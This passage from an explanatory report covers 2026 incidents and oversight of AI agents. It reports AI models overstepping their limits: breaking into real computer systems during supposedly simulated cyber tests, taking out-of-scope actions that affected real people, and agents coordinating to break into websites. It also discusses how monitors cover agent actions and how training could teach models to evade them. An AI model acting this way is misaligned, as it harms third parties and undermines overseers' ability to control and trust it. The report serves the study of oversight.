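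One of the forms was a false tip about a murder, sent to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the October cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July. Сизов notes that this suggests the company knew too little in real time about what its models were doing.

### Searching for what went unnoticed

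Anthropic had announced more serious incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In three cases, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

That search missed a fourth incident because its list of transcripts was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the list left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent testing organisation, and discovered an incident from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. IMDA warns of the same difficulty when departments create agents without a central register.

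Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed these because there were too many for people to read. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is fairly strong evidence that few similar break-ins remain in those records, but it is weaker than the size of the search suggests because Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models. If the reviewer, like the original model, mistook a real target for a simulated one, it might have missed the break-in. Reading a random sample of the remaining transcripts by hand would test for this, but with so few incidents among hundreds of millions of records, a sample would reveal the mistake only if it were fairly common.

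Outsiders were the first to report another case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

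This is one of the few reports that give the number of runs as well as the number of failures. The failure rate is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The model was running without its normal safeguards and had been asked to attack a network, so the rate shouldn't be applied to office agents. No comparable figure has appeared for ordinary fleets.

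#### What companies choose to report

Anthropic and OpenAI decide largely for themselves what to disclose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, is voluntary and came with six reports from the previous six months. OpenAI may have published so few because serious problems are rare, because it detects few of them, or because it considers few worth publishing. Both companies have a commercial interest in describing their incidents as minor and resolved. But Anthropic published the incident it had first missed, even though it embarrassed the company and outsiders might never have discovered it.

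Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, except in some high-risk tests, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. A company that reviews a random 10% of its transcripts has a 90% chance of missing a break-in that appears in only one of them. Anthropic also found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

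The reports also contain little about how agents fail together. Each of the four break-ins Anthropic examined involved a single Claude instance that made no attempt to coordinate with other agents. According to Сизов, though, OpenAI's agents have worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, while looking for information. If agents can share a way around a restriction, blocking the one that found it is not enough, because the others can use it too.

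### What the monitors cover

By October, OpenAI had combined four automated layers of monitoring, listed in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026): activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. An activation probe is a small program that looks for warning signs in a model's activations, which OpenAI can read in all its own models. People respond to what the four layers find.

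The system covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In March, OpenAI said that it monitored over 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*). That figure did not cover training runs or evaluations, where several of the incidents of 2026 took place. Outside testers also found gaps in the monitoring system as it stood in July (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

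Coverage is the share of actions a monitor examines, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor catches. If harmful actions are equally common among examined and unexamined actions, a monitor that covers 99.9% of actions and detects 90% of the harmful ones it examines will catch 89.9% of all harmful actions. Full coverage would raise this by only 0.1 percentage points. But harmful actions may well be more common among the unexamined ones, because a persistent agent tends to end up wherever nothing blocks it. OpenAI tests detection separately, using recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic.

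Anthropic's newer monitor acts faster than one that reads transcripts later. When a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's July monitor instead paused the session and let the user resume it. Ending the task is safer, but a false alarm then wastes hours of work. Letting the user decide avoids this, but the user wants the task finished and may not recognise the danger.

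Both companies also have to avoid training their models to evade monitoring. If training penalises every action that a monitor flags, a model can improve its score by avoiding the action or by disguising it. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier it uses during training so that it would not reward evasion. ADS engineers never had this problem, because the components they tested, such as track detectors, do not learn which faults a tester looks for.

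### AI agents in the ATOS control room

JR East and Hitachi have tried AI agents inside an ADS, in a more limited role. When one device in ATOS breaks down, the devices linked to it raise alarms at the same time. The dispatcher sees all these alarms on screen while also receiving reports from workers on site, and has to work out which device failed, usually by searching through long manuals. If the manuals do not help, the dispatcher asks a more experienced colleague, which delays the repair further.

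The two companies agreed in June 2025 to test whether agents could shorten this search, according to Hitachi's *日立、JR 東日本における輸送の安定性向上に向け、鉄道運行管理システムにて初めて AI エージェントを活用する共同検証に合意* (2025). They planned to adapt an LLM using JR East's system specifications and Hitachi's equipment documents and operating experience. The agents follow fault-response scenarios that reproduce experts' reasoning. They suggest where the fault is and how to respond, and the dispatcher decides what to do. Hitachi has not published a list of forbidden actions, but the agents it describes have no power to set routes, change timetables or switch off equipment.

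Hitachi's *Railway Systems* (2026) reported in May that the trial was complete but did not give its results. The trial was meant to measure whether dispatchers needed less time and effort. Hitachi now wants to make the agents more accurate. It had earlier named maintenance and system design as possible further uses.

Whether such an agent saves time depends on how often it is right. Suppose a dispatcher needs 40 minutes to find a fault alone. If the agent's suggestion is correct, the dispatcher confirms it and finishes in 15 minutes. If it is wrong, the dispatcher spends 25 minutes on it before giving up and starting the usual 40-minute search, for a total of 65 minutes. The average is 25 minutes if the agent is right 80% of the time, but 40 minutes if it is right only half the time, which is no faster than working alone.

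A wrong suggestion could also lead the dispatcher to disconnect a healthy device and prolong the disruption. The interlocking should still prevent a collision, as it should when the mistake is the dispatcher's own.
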